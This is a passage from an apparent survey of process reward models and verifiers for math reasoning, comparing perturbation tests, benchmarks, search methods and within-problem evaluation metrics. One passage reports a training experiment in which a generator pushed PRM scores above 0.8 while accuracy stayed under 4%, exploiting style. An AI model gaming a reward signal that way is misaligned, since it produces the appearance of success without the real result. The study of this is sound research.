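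| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Use more words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Change numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Swap the question for another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
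| Remove the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording moved most scores by less than 0.1, which is a good result, but a shift of 0.05 can reverse the order of two candidates whose scores differ by less than that.

The paper's results for swapped questions are inconsistent. According to its main text and charts, the most common change in Skywork's scores was a drop of about 0.8, while Qwen's scores mostly stayed high. But the table reports a larger average drop for Qwen. It gives Skywork a mean change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of Skywork's scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. It is therefore unclear which PRM detects a mismatched question more reliably.

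When a false assumption was added, Qwen's scores either dropped by about 1 or barely changed. If every score fell into one of these two groups, the mean change of −0.78 would imply that about 78% of them dropped. Skywork's scores changed much less, but this may not be a fault. In the paper's example, GPT-4o adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step without changing the calculation. The addition makes the step wrong but leaves the final answer the same, so it should lower a score for step correctness but barely affect a prediction of success.

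Both PRMs reacted most to changed numbers. One example changes a man's walk to work to 8 miles in the question but leaves it at 3 miles in the solution. This edit changes far less text than replacing the whole question.

### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, changed the question in similar ways and also checked whether the ranking of candidates changed. They used a smaller Skywork PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters. As with the Qwen averages above, removing the question affected the scores least, and changing its numbers affected them most.

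With 16 candidates per problem, the PRM chose a correct solution 66.5% of the time on average across four mathematics benchmarks, and 66.1% of the time without the question. On MATH-500, accuracy was slightly higher without the question (86.0% against 85.4%). Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is coherent more than whether it solves the problem.

Some explanations are less worrying. All the candidates for a problem answer the same question, so removing the question may shift their scores together and leave their order unchanged. Solutions also tend to repeat the numbers they need from the question. And the PRM's accuracy had little room to fall, since a single sample was already right 64.4% of the time.

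The ranking result also affects how to interpret the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, because three of their four harmful changes alter the question, which is the same for all rival candidates. Only the false assumption makes two solutions to the same problem differ.

### Restating, reordering and sounding confident

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested larger changes that should still leave a solution's correctness alone:

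- **Step inflation** adds steps that only restate earlier ones.
- **Reordering** moves steps that don't depend on each other.
- **Confidence markers** put phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition" in front of steps.

The researchers used 4,687 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for 1,000 problems. In half of them, the same model introduced a calculation error, a logical inversion or a sign flip near the middle and made the later steps follow from it. They then measured how strongly each PRM's scores correlated with correctness, before and after each change, and included a prompted language model for comparison.

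| Scorer | Correlation before | Drop from step inflation | Drop from reordering | Drop from confidence markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Prompted Llama-3-8B | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

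Reordering hurt Math-Shepherd and Skywork most, while step inflation hurt Qwen and DeepSeek most. RLHFlow's correlation was already so low that it had little room to fall. Confidence markers had little effect, which agrees with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that rewording has small effects.

If right and wrong solutions are equally common and each group's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, Math-Shepherd's correlation of 0.381 means that a random right solution outscores a random wrong one 72% of the time. Under the same assumptions, reordering lowers this to 63%, and step inflation lowers Qwen's rate from 75% to 70%. These figures mix solutions to different problems, so they don't give the error rate for near-identical pairs. That rate could be calculated from the data, which includes solutions that differ from a correct one by an inserted error and its consequences,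 but the paper doesn't report it.

The results for step inflation depend heavily on how the researchers combined the step scores. They used the mean for every PRM, although Tiwari and colleagues considered the minimum right for Qwen and the last score right for Skywork. If m added steps have an average score of r′, and the k original steps average r, the mean changes by

m(r′ − r) / (k + m),

as long as the original step scores stay the same. Suppose a wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, for a mean of 0.6. Three restatements that score 0.95 each raise the mean to 0.775, but the minimum stays at 0.1. Under the minimum, restatements can help only by raising the scores of later steps. Shihab and colleagues report that step inflation raised 47.6% of Qwen's scores by more than a tenth of their original value. This probably overstates the risk for a search that uses the minimum.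 The relative threshold also counts tiny increases, such as a rise from 0.05 to 0.056.

The reordering test also departs from a neutral shuffle. One rule reverses the steps where their dependencies allow it, and the other two move the step that the PRM scored highest to the front or the back. Some reorderings may also have damaged the reasoning. Three annotators checked 500 changed solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid. At that rate, reordering would spoil about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions, but the researchers removed only 313 in total, for any reason. A lower score could be justified for the invalid solutions that remained.

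### Results by type of error

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared PRMs across types of flaw. Most of its 6,216 test cases are correct solutions from PRM800K that GPT-4o rewrote to contain a given type of flaw. Annotators checked a tenth of the cases and found the changes reasonable in over 92% of those. The scores below combine performance on right and wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50.

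| Flaw | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.5 | 49.0 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 55.1 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 57.6 | 81.6 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 56.3 | 66.3 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 67.3 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 69.1 | 82.1 |
| Contradiction of an established fact | 61.5 | 71.8 | 84.8 |
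| False statement made with confidence | 64.2 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| None (other correct solutions) | 95.3 | 99.7 | 96.2 |

Subtly altered statements are the closest match to a flipped sign. PRMs did poorly on them compared with people, but slightly better than their overall average of 57.7, so subtle flaws don't seem to be the hardest to detect. Redundant steps were harder, perhaps because a redundant step can still be true. Missing conditions were also harder, and detecting them means identifying something that isn't in the text. A version of the PRM in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) shows a similar pattern, scoring 75.8 on confident false statements, 69.2 on subtle alterations, 60.3 on missing conditions and 51.7 on redundancy.

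Many low scores come from PRMs that accept too many wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the right steps but rejected only 21.2% of the wrong ones. For RLHFlow's DeepSeek-based PRM, the figures were 95.0% and 13.0%. These figures depend on the threshold for accepting a step, so they don't measure how well the PRMs rank candidates.

Song and colleagues found that PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, were better at detecting errors that came later in the solution. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that models often flag errors late. Because of both problems, beam search may discard the correct prefix before the wrong one's score falls.

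PRMBench has weaknesses as a test of near-identical candidates. Its cases contain 2.1 wrong steps on average, so many have more than one flaw. In the paper's worked example, the original solution multiplies sines, and GPT-4o inserts a detour through the formula for adding them. PRMBench labels the whole detour wrong, although the formula is true and the first two lines that apply it are correct. The first false equation comes four steps into the detour. Math-Shepherd gave that equation 73.8 out of 100, almost the same as the 74.1 it gave the start of the detour. ReasonEval-7B lowered its score to 49.2 at the false equation, but had given an earlier correct step only 20.5.

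Some PRMs may also have an advantage because their training data included PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such models out when it uses PRMBench.

### Changing one word or one number

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an early one-word test of reward models that score whole responses. One model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat that used the word "superposition", and 4.47 to the same explanation with "entanglement" wrongly substituted. A version of the wrong answer with an extra clause got 4.66. The model ranked the one-word pair correctly, but only by 0.01, while the extra clause raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19.

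Liu, Yao and colleagues also varied style and correctness together. To score near-identical candidates, a model must likewise detect errors while ignoring differences in style. They wrote each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The model with the best average chose the right answer in 74.7% of pairs with matching styles. When the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, this fell to 46.6% overall and 28.4% in mathematics. The two answers in each mathematics pair were sampled separately from GPT-4o, so they can differ by much more than one error.

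*reWordBench* (2025) likewise found that leading reward models are brittle to small changes that preserve meaning. Its 28 kinds of change fall into three families, one of which imitates the noise in everyday text, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). The two PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested seem steadier, but they faced milder changes. None of the PRM tests above compares a reworded correct solution with a wrong one in the original wording.

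Results are more favourable when the experiment makes a single change to a calculation. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) swaps an operator or corrupts a number in a correct GSM8K solution and keeps the final answer. Its reward model scores every token, and the test locates the error at the largest drop in score between neighbouring tokens. The paper reports that the reward is sensitive to where the reasoning first goes wrong, and shows an example with a sharp drop at the first wrong step. This is evidence that a learned scorer can react to a very small error. But the test compares scores within one solution, whereas a search needs the wrong solution to score below a right one.

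*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests prompted language models as judges, using a design that would also suit PRMs well. It makes one unchanged copy and four faulty copies of each of 720 solutions. In one type of faulty copy, a program replaces a single number near the middle of the solution with a close value, by shifting it by one or two, swapping two digits or changing one digit. The final answer stays correct, and the copy keeps the original style because no language model writes the error.

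Small errors can also escape prompted judges outside mathematics. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) plants seven errors, one at a time, in copies of a project that got 95% without them. Only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially. Removing a latitude adjustment from the project's model, while the project's paper still described it, left the average mark at 90%. Claiming a causal effect when the project's model estimated only an association left it at 93%.

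### How often the wrong candidate would win

We can't tell from an average change in score how often a search would choose wrongly. Suppose one PRM lowers every faulty solution's score by 0.30, while another lowers 40% of the scores by 0.80 and raises the other 60% by 0.033. Both have an average ΔR of −0.30, but the first PRM ranks every pair correctly and the second gets 60% of them wrong.

For the false assumptions in *Reward Under Attack*, Skywork's score changes had a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If they were normally distributed, the faulty version would score higher in 31% of pairs. The same calculation gives about 1% for Qwen, but Qwen's scores fall into two groups, so a normal distribution doesn't suit them. If 22% of Qwen's scores barely moved, and half of those rose slightly, the faulty version would score higher in 11% of pairs. Counting the pairs in which the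 faulty version scored higher would give the actual rates for both models without any new data.

Even that count would apply only to the errors the researchers chose to insert. GPT-4o wrote the changes in both *Reward Under Attack* and *PRMBench*, and its mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those a generator makes while trying to solve the problem. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) distinguishes inserted errors from a model's own and finds that training on inserted errors doesn't teach a model to correct itself. That study concerns generators, but its result is a reason for caution about scorers too. Rule-based edits avoid a second model's style, though they may produce errors a generator would seldom make.

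Results on edited solutions also do little to predict which PRM selects best. Song and colleagues had each of seven PRMs choose among eight solutions per problem. The PRMs' average accuracies were all between 72.7% and 75.1%, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. The rank correlation between the two was −0.05, but the accuracies were so similar that there was little difference to predict.

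### Fluency or logic

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than "reasoning verifiers". Their rewording tests can't establish this, because the reworded solutions are as fluent as the originals. A direct test would be to make a correct solution clumsy or ungrammatical and see whether its score falls.

The inserted errors are better evidence, and they suggest that Qwen responds to more than fluency. A solution with a false assumption still reads well, and changing the numbers in a question doesn't alter the solution's wording. A scorer that responded only to fluency would hardly react to either change, but Qwen's average score fell by 0.78 for false assumptions and 0.85 for changed numbers. The case that the scorer relies on fluency is stronger for Skywork, which reacted weakly to false assumptions. However, a scorer that predicts whether a solution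 will reach the right answer should also react weakly to an error that leaves the answer intact.

The best support for the claim comes from a training experiment in which Tiwari and colleagues used PRM scores as the only reward for a small generator. The scores rose above 0.8 while accuracy on contest problems stayed below 4%. Under Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in score, so style can raise scores when a generator learns to exploit it. A search that picks among ordinary samples optimizes much less strongly for the score.

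The tests fit a narrower claim, that PRMs detect some kinds of error well and miss others, and that these kinds vary between PRMs. For near-identical candidates, missed errors are probably a bigger problem than sensitivity to wording. Rephrasing shifted the two PRMs' scores by 0.02 or less on average. But when a PRM misses an error, the right and wrong candidates score almost the same, so even a shift that small can decide which one the search keeps.

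## Selection experiments with many candidates

A selection experiment tests a scorer on the generator's own mistakes instead of inserted ones. The generator produces N solutions to each problem, and researchers compare the scorer's choice with a majority vote and with oracle selection, which picks a correct solution whenever there is one. Suppose the generator produces at least one correct solution for 80 of 100 problems, and the scorer picks a correct one for 72. The scorer chose a wrong solution for eight problems that had a correct one, and no scorer could have solved the other 20 from these candidates.

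The distance to the oracle is therefore only an upper bound on the accuracy lost to near-identical candidates, because it includes every failed selection, whatever the cause. The scorer may have failed to separate two solutions that differ in one sign, or it may have given a higher score to a solution with an entirely different and wrong method.

### Eight solutions on 23 test sets

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) made this comparison in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released. They used 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions.

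| Method | Average accuracy | Text generated, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection from eight solutions | 79.8% | 82 |
| Best-of-8 by last step score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% | 82 |
| Beam search, width 4, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 |
| Beam search, width 4, newest score | 71.8% | 202 |
| Greedy search, 6 next steps sampled | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 next steps sampled | 71.2% | 187 |
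| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

The PRM recovered 1.3 of the 8.4 points between the majority vote and the oracle, a small gain but fairly consistent across the test sets (p = 0.010). Beam search generated about two and a half times as much text as best-of-8 but was no more accurate, and the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.19 for the better beam variant).

The gap between best-of-8 and the oracle varied widely across test sets. It was 1.3 points on GSM8K, 4.1 on MATH and 13.5 on OlympiadBench. The three largest gaps, of 16 to 19 points, came from multiple-choice sets. With four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time, so the oracle score includes lucky guesses that a scorer of reasoning should reject. Without those three sets, the average gap falls from 7.1 to 5.5 points.

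Tree search can also exceed the oracle figure, because it generates different candidates. The better beam variant solved nine of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, although the eight independent samples contained a correct answer for only seven. Cinquin and colleagues don't report how often the beams contained a correct solution. The gap between 71.9% and 79.8% therefore combines failures to choose a correct solution with failures to generate one.

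### Why early scores hurt tree search more

Cinquin and colleagues blame the weak results of tree search on unreliable scores for unfinished solutions. They measured how strongly the PRM's score at each step correlated with the correctness of the final answer, and found a correlation of about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Under the assumptions used earlier for Math-Shepherd's correlation, a randomly chosen correct solution would outscore a randomly chosen incorrect one 79% of the time near the end and 71% of the time ten steps earlier.

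The paper's measurements show that the scores are least informative early in a solution, when many steps are still to come. Its statement that reliability degrades "with reasoning depth" could wrongly suggest that later steps get less reliable scores.

Best-of-N by last score uses only the most informative score of each solution. Beam search also relies on early scores, and it can't recover a candidate once it has dropped it. The good result for Monte Carlo tree search fits this explanation, because the version in this experiment completes every solution before scoring it. One unusual result lowers its average: it got 31.7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions where the majority vote got 72.9%. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0%, against 72.6% for best-of-8, but it generates eleven times as much text.

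A falling correlation doesn't prove that the PRM makes bigger errors on early steps. Suppose half of all prefixes lead to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A scorer that knew these rates exactly would still correlate with the final result at only 0.44, because the later steps haven't been generated yet. Zhang and colleagues also trained this PRM to judge steps, not to predict answers, so it can be right about an early step even if a later mistake ruins the solution. The comparison across steps also uses different solutions at different steps. The average solution had 9.7 steps, so only longer solutions have a score from ten steps before the end, and those probably belong to harder problems.

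Search depth can also affect how similar the candidates are. Right after the generator writes 3x + 6 in one candidate instead of 3x − 6, the two prefixes differ by one character. By the end, the solutions differ in several lines and give different answers. Beam search has to choose between the candidates when they are most alike, whereas best-of-N compares them once they are complete and the error has affected later steps.

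### When search falls behind plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage doesn't depend on which finished solution is chosen, so any loss comes from the candidates that the search generated and kept. They compared beam search with the same number of independently sampled solutions. They scored candidates with PRMs and outcome value models (OVMs), which are trained only on final answers but also score prefixes.

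Search did better with one finished solution and worse with 32. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, on MATH problems with a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek generator. "Unseen" means that the training data contained no problems of that difficulty level.

| Scorer and number of solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 4 | Level 4, unseen | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, unseen |
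|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, 1 | +11.6 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| OVM, 32 | −3.1 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Dalal and colleagues raised accuracy by widening a PRM-guided beam from one to four. Their finding is consistent with these results because their beams were small and they measured the accuracy of the chosen answer instead of coverage.

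Yu and colleagues examined OVM-guided searches that kept eight of 64 prefixes at each step. They continued each prefix several times and called it valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, there was a step where valid prefixes existed but the OVM selected none of them. In the rest, the generator produced no valid prefix at some step. With the 16 continuations used on MATH, however, even a prefix that leads to the right answer only 5% of the time would count as valid in 56% of cases. Some of the valid prefixes that the OVM dropped may therefore have been poor ones that it was right to drop.

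Picking prefixes almost at random worked better than picking the eight with the highest scores. Yu and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities and sampled from them. At their highest setting, a prefix with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, yet the search kept a valid prefix more often than under strict ranking, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the unseen levels. A beam needs only one valid prefix to survive, so spreading the choices helps. If the prefixes the OVM scores highest are variations on one mistake, strict ranking fills all eight places with versions of it. The results fit this explanation, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure how similar the selected prefixes were. Exact copies are unlikely to be the reason, because the search already prioritised steps that weren't duplicates.

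### More samples and easy problems

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-N with larger pools of candidates. They used the term "rewarding curse" in an earlier version of the paper. Accuracy stopped rising after a small number of samples per problem, while the share of problems with a correct solution in the pool kept growing. As the pool grew, the chosen answer changed from right to wrong more often with reward models than with a majority vote.

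Agrawal and colleagues showed that when a scorer can only accept or reject, accuracy levels off once the pool almost always contains an accepted candidate, so a plateau alone isn't surprising. Results by difficulty are more informative. Li, Cao and colleagues grouped the MATH-500 problems by how often a three-billion-parameter Qwen generator solved them in ten attempts. They then used Skywork's outcome reward model (ORM) and process reward model (PRM) to choose among 128 solutions.

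| Difficulty group | Problems | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (9 or 10 of 10 correct) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (0 or 1 of 10 correct) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

Compared with the majority vote, the PRM solved about 40 fewer problems in the two easiest groups and 22 more in the hardest. In the easiest group, a randomly chosen solution would be right at least roughly 90% of the time, so the PRM did no better than picking at random. Independent noise in the scores can't explain this, because the top-scored solution would still be right more often than a random one. The PRM must have given some wrong solutions systematically high scores.

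This isn't true of all easy problems. On GSM8K, the same PRM chose a correct solution for 98.3% of the easiest group of problems. Its overall accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 83.2% for majority vote.

### Are rare wrong answers really favoured?

Li and colleagues then took the highest-scoring wrong solution to each problem and counted how often its answer appeared in the whole pool. For most problems, that answer appeared fewer than five times, and common wrong answers seldom scored highest. Their explanation is that reward models learn from a limited range of solutions, and that a larger pool contains more unusual errors that the models can't judge.

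However, rare answers would often score highest even if rarity had no effect on the scores. Suppose a pool has 40 wrong solutions. Twenty give the same wrong answer, and the other 20 each give a different one. If the scores of all 40 are independent and follow the same distribution, one of the rare answers scores highest half the time. The paper gives no such baseline, so its counts don't show how much of the pattern comes from the scorer.

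Similarity makes this problem worse. If the 20 solutions with the common answer are near-identical and get the same score, together they have only one chance at a high score, while the rare answers have 20. A rare answer then ranks first in 20 of 21 cases, or 95% of the time. A scorer with no special weakness for unfamiliar errors could therefore produce nearly the whole pattern just by scoring similar solutions alike. Shuffling the scores among the wrong solutions to each problem would give the simple baseline. Grouping those solutions by answer and shuffling the scores between groups would give a rough baseline that also accounts for similarity.

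A rare answer can also come from a solution that closely resembles the correct one. In the algebra problem, x = 1 might appear once in 50 samples, even though the first line of its solution differs from the correct line by only one character. That solution would be a near-identical candidate with a rare wrong answer.

### Diversity and closeness

Li and colleagues also found that more varied candidates made selection worse. Best-of-N accuracy fell steadily as the sampling temperature rose, which makes the generator's text more random, while the majority vote and the oracle held steady up to a temperature of 0.9. In Monte Carlo tree search, accuracy was highest with five children per node and fell in wider trees. The best maximum depth was three or five steps.

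A higher temperature should make candidates less alike and therefore easier to select between, but it also produces more wrong solutions and more kinds of mistakes, some of which the scorer may miss. The result above therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that closeness causes the errors. Widening the tree also leaves fewer simulations for each branch when the total is fixed. In *BPP-Search*, Wang, Yu and colleagues solved slightly fewer problems with a wider beam, and they blamed similar candidates.

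Both explanations can hold at once, because closeness shrinks the expected score gap and an unfamiliar mistake increases the scoring error. A strange slip in an otherwise ordinary solution could do both. If closeness causes the wrong selections, a winning wrong solution should resemble a correct one in the pool and beat it by a small margin, whereas if unfamiliarity causes them, the wrong solution should often beat correct ones that look quite different, sometimes by a large margin.

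The temperature result is evidence against similarity between candidates being the main cause of failure in best-of-N, where the candidates are separate solutions. It is weaker evidence for beam search, where sibling candidates share everything except their last step. None of the experiments in this section measured how closely the chosen wrong candidates resembled the rejected correct ones.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence for unfamiliarity. The researchers scored the same step repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the PRM, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Greater variation in the scores means that the training data did less to determine what score the PRM should give. On 50 MATH-500 problems, the scores of two PRMs varied more when the solutions came from a generator unlike the one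 used to produce their training data.

In one beam search, Math-Shepherd's PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. The standard deviation was about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one, so the wrong step's lead of 0.09 was half the standard deviation of its own score. If the PRM's internal vectors for the two steps had been almost the same, their scores should have varied by similar amounts. The PRM therefore seems to have failed because the wrong step was unfamiliar to it, not because the two steps were too similar. However, this is a single example, and both steps came from the same generator. Song, Ma and colleagues call the wrong step unfamiliar, but their only measure of unfamiliarity is the variance.

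In Yu and colleagues' experiment, leaving a difficulty level out of the training data increased the OVM's loss at 32 solutions by 6.5 and 8.9 points, but the PRM's by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The PRM's losses were already around 40 points before this increase. The generator hadn't trained on the omitted levels either, so even the OVM's extra loss may not be due to the scorer alone.

### A search that groups solutions by answer

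Li and colleagues used their findings to design a clustering search, which works as follows:

1. Sample 16 complete solutions. If they all give the same answer, stop and return the one with the highest score.
2. Group the solutions by final answer and add up the scores in each group. Take the best solution from the top group, or from the top two groups when the scorer is a PRM.
3. Keep the first step of each selected solution and have the generator write several new endings, each in one go.
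4. Group and select again, keeping one more step each round, until the tree reaches its maximum depth of three.

Adding up scores, as in weighted voting, makes a rare wrong solution with a high score less likely to win. If the model writes each ending in one go, the scorer judges only finished solutions, which also avoids the problem with early scores.

With the three-billion-parameter Qwen generator, the method reached 69.8% on MATH-500 using the ORM, 3.2 points above the best alternative, and 75.6% using the PRM, 3.0 points above beam search. On GSM8K it gained one point with the PRM and lost one with the ORM. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama generator and the PRM, it led by 5 points on 200 MATH problems.

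Li and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, using the ORM and 200 MATH problems. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.5% without grouping, and to 64.0% when the search built its solutions step by step instead of writing the endings in one go. Stopping early made no difference to accuracy on MATH but saved computation.

Grouping doesn't help every method. On MATH-500, weighted voting was 2.0 points better than plain best-of-N with the ORM but 1.4 points worse with the PRM. The gains also don't distinguish between closeness and unfamiliarity as explanations, because grouping both puts two near-identical solutions with different answers into separate groups and outvotes a lone unfamiliar mistake.

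### Larger pools with stronger scorers

Cinquin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used small open models, so their results may not hold for stronger scorers. Cinquin and colleagues tested one generator and one PRM, each with seven billion parameters. Li and colleagues used generators with between three and 14 billion parameters, and did most of their analysis on the two with three billion and eight billion.

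Some later scorers keep improving as the pool grows. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier to judge whether a whole solution is correct. With a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the verifier, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.8% with 32 samples to 76.2% with 64 and 79.0% with 128. With a larger but older Qwen model that lacked this training, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.0% over the same range. The trained version built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%, so the training alone doesn't remove the plateau. On GSM8K, where there was little room to improve, accuracy stayed at about 93% even with the Qwen3 verifier.

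*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports larger gains over a single sample. Its verifier judges complete solutions, and best-of-N selection raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME problems and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT problems. These gains show that the verifier is useful, but without an oracle figure they don't show how many correct solutions it missed.

The newer evidence on PRMs is less clear. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a PRM that slightly outperformed Qwen's in best-of-N on MATH-500, averaged over six generators. But its scores are also averaged over pools of 8 to 128 solutions, which hides any plateau as the pools grow.

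A cleaner design keeps only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution in the pool. Oracle selection then scores 100%, so every error is a failed selection. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses this design with 32 solutions per problem. On 3,483 problems from Countdown, a number puzzle, its verifier chose wrongly 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for majority vote. According to the paper, wrong solutions to these puzzles are often long because the generator tries many ideas before it gives up. Many right and wrong solutions therefore differ visibly in length, so the low error rate doesn't show that the verifier could separate two solutions of equal length that differ in one sign.

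## How to test whether a verifier separates right from wrong

Most tests of a scorer pool candidates from many problems, but a search chooses among candidates for a single problem. A scorer can do well on the pool and still misrank every pair from the same problem. The table gives invented scores for two problems with ten candidates each.

| Problem | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
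| Easy | 9, each scoring 0.90 | 1, scoring 0.92 |
| Hard | 1, scoring 0.08 | 9, each scoring 0.10 |

A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct example scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The pool has 10 × 10 = 100 correct-incorrect pairs. The correct candidate scores higher in 81 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. In all 81, the correct candidate comes from the easy problem and scores 0.90, while the incorrect one comes from the hard problem and scores 0.10. A score threshold of 0.5 also classifies 18 of the 20 candidates correctly. But only 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same problem, and the incorrect candidate scores higher in all 18, so best-of-10 would return a wrong solution to both problems.

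Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-problem part is 0 and the between-problem part is 81/82, which again gives 0.81. In a test with 500 problems and equally many candidates for each, λ is at most 1/500. If the test has only one solution per problem, λ is zero and the result contains no information about ranking within a problem.

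Real scores show the same gap between pooled and within-problem AUROC. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses a model's internal vectors after only four tokens to predict whether its solution will be right. The AUROC was 0.849 when solutions to different problems were pooled, but 0.496, no better than chance, among solutions to the same problem. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of problem difficulty that ignored the text of the solution reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873.

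Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four measures of a generator's certainty about its own text on five reasoning models. In all 20 combinations of measure and model, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Pooling answers from different questions can even reverse the ranking of two methods, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out. Neither study tested PRMs, but cross-entropy training similarly rewards PRMs for recognising difficulty.

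### Measures within one problem

Suppose a problem has c correct candidates and w wrong ones, which makes c × w pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. Four measures describe how well a scorer separates the candidates in these pairs.

**Pairwise accuracy** is

A = ( wins + ½ · ties ) / ( c · w ),

where a win is a pair in which the correct candidate scores higher. This is the AUROC for a single problem. Zhou and colleagues leave out problems whose candidates are all right or all wrong, and average A over the rest. Pooling the pairs instead would give some problems much more weight. With 32 candidates, a problem with 16 correct ones supplies 256 pairs, and a problem with one correct candidate supplies only 31.

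Half credit for a tie matches the average result of a search that breaks ties at random. If the search instead keeps whichever candidate comes first in a list, the test should apply that rule.

The **tie rate** is the fraction of correct-wrong pairs in which both solutions get the same score, ties / (c · w). For example, one scorer ranks the correct solution higher in 60% of pairs and lower in 40%, while another ranks it higher in 20% and ties on 80%. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 60% if ties count as half, but the second may only have a rounding problem, which ranking by logits could solve.

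The **score-gap distribution** covers the difference

G = score of the correct candidate − score of the wrong candidate

over all pairs. Its median and its 5th and 95th percentiles are more informative than the mean, which can hide a minority of large reversals. It also helps to plot pairwise accuracy against the absolute size of the gap. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) did this for language models' confidence in their own answers and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the gap. If a PRM behaves the same way, a search could treat a small gap as a reason to keep both candidates.

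The **recovered share** measures selection from the whole pool:

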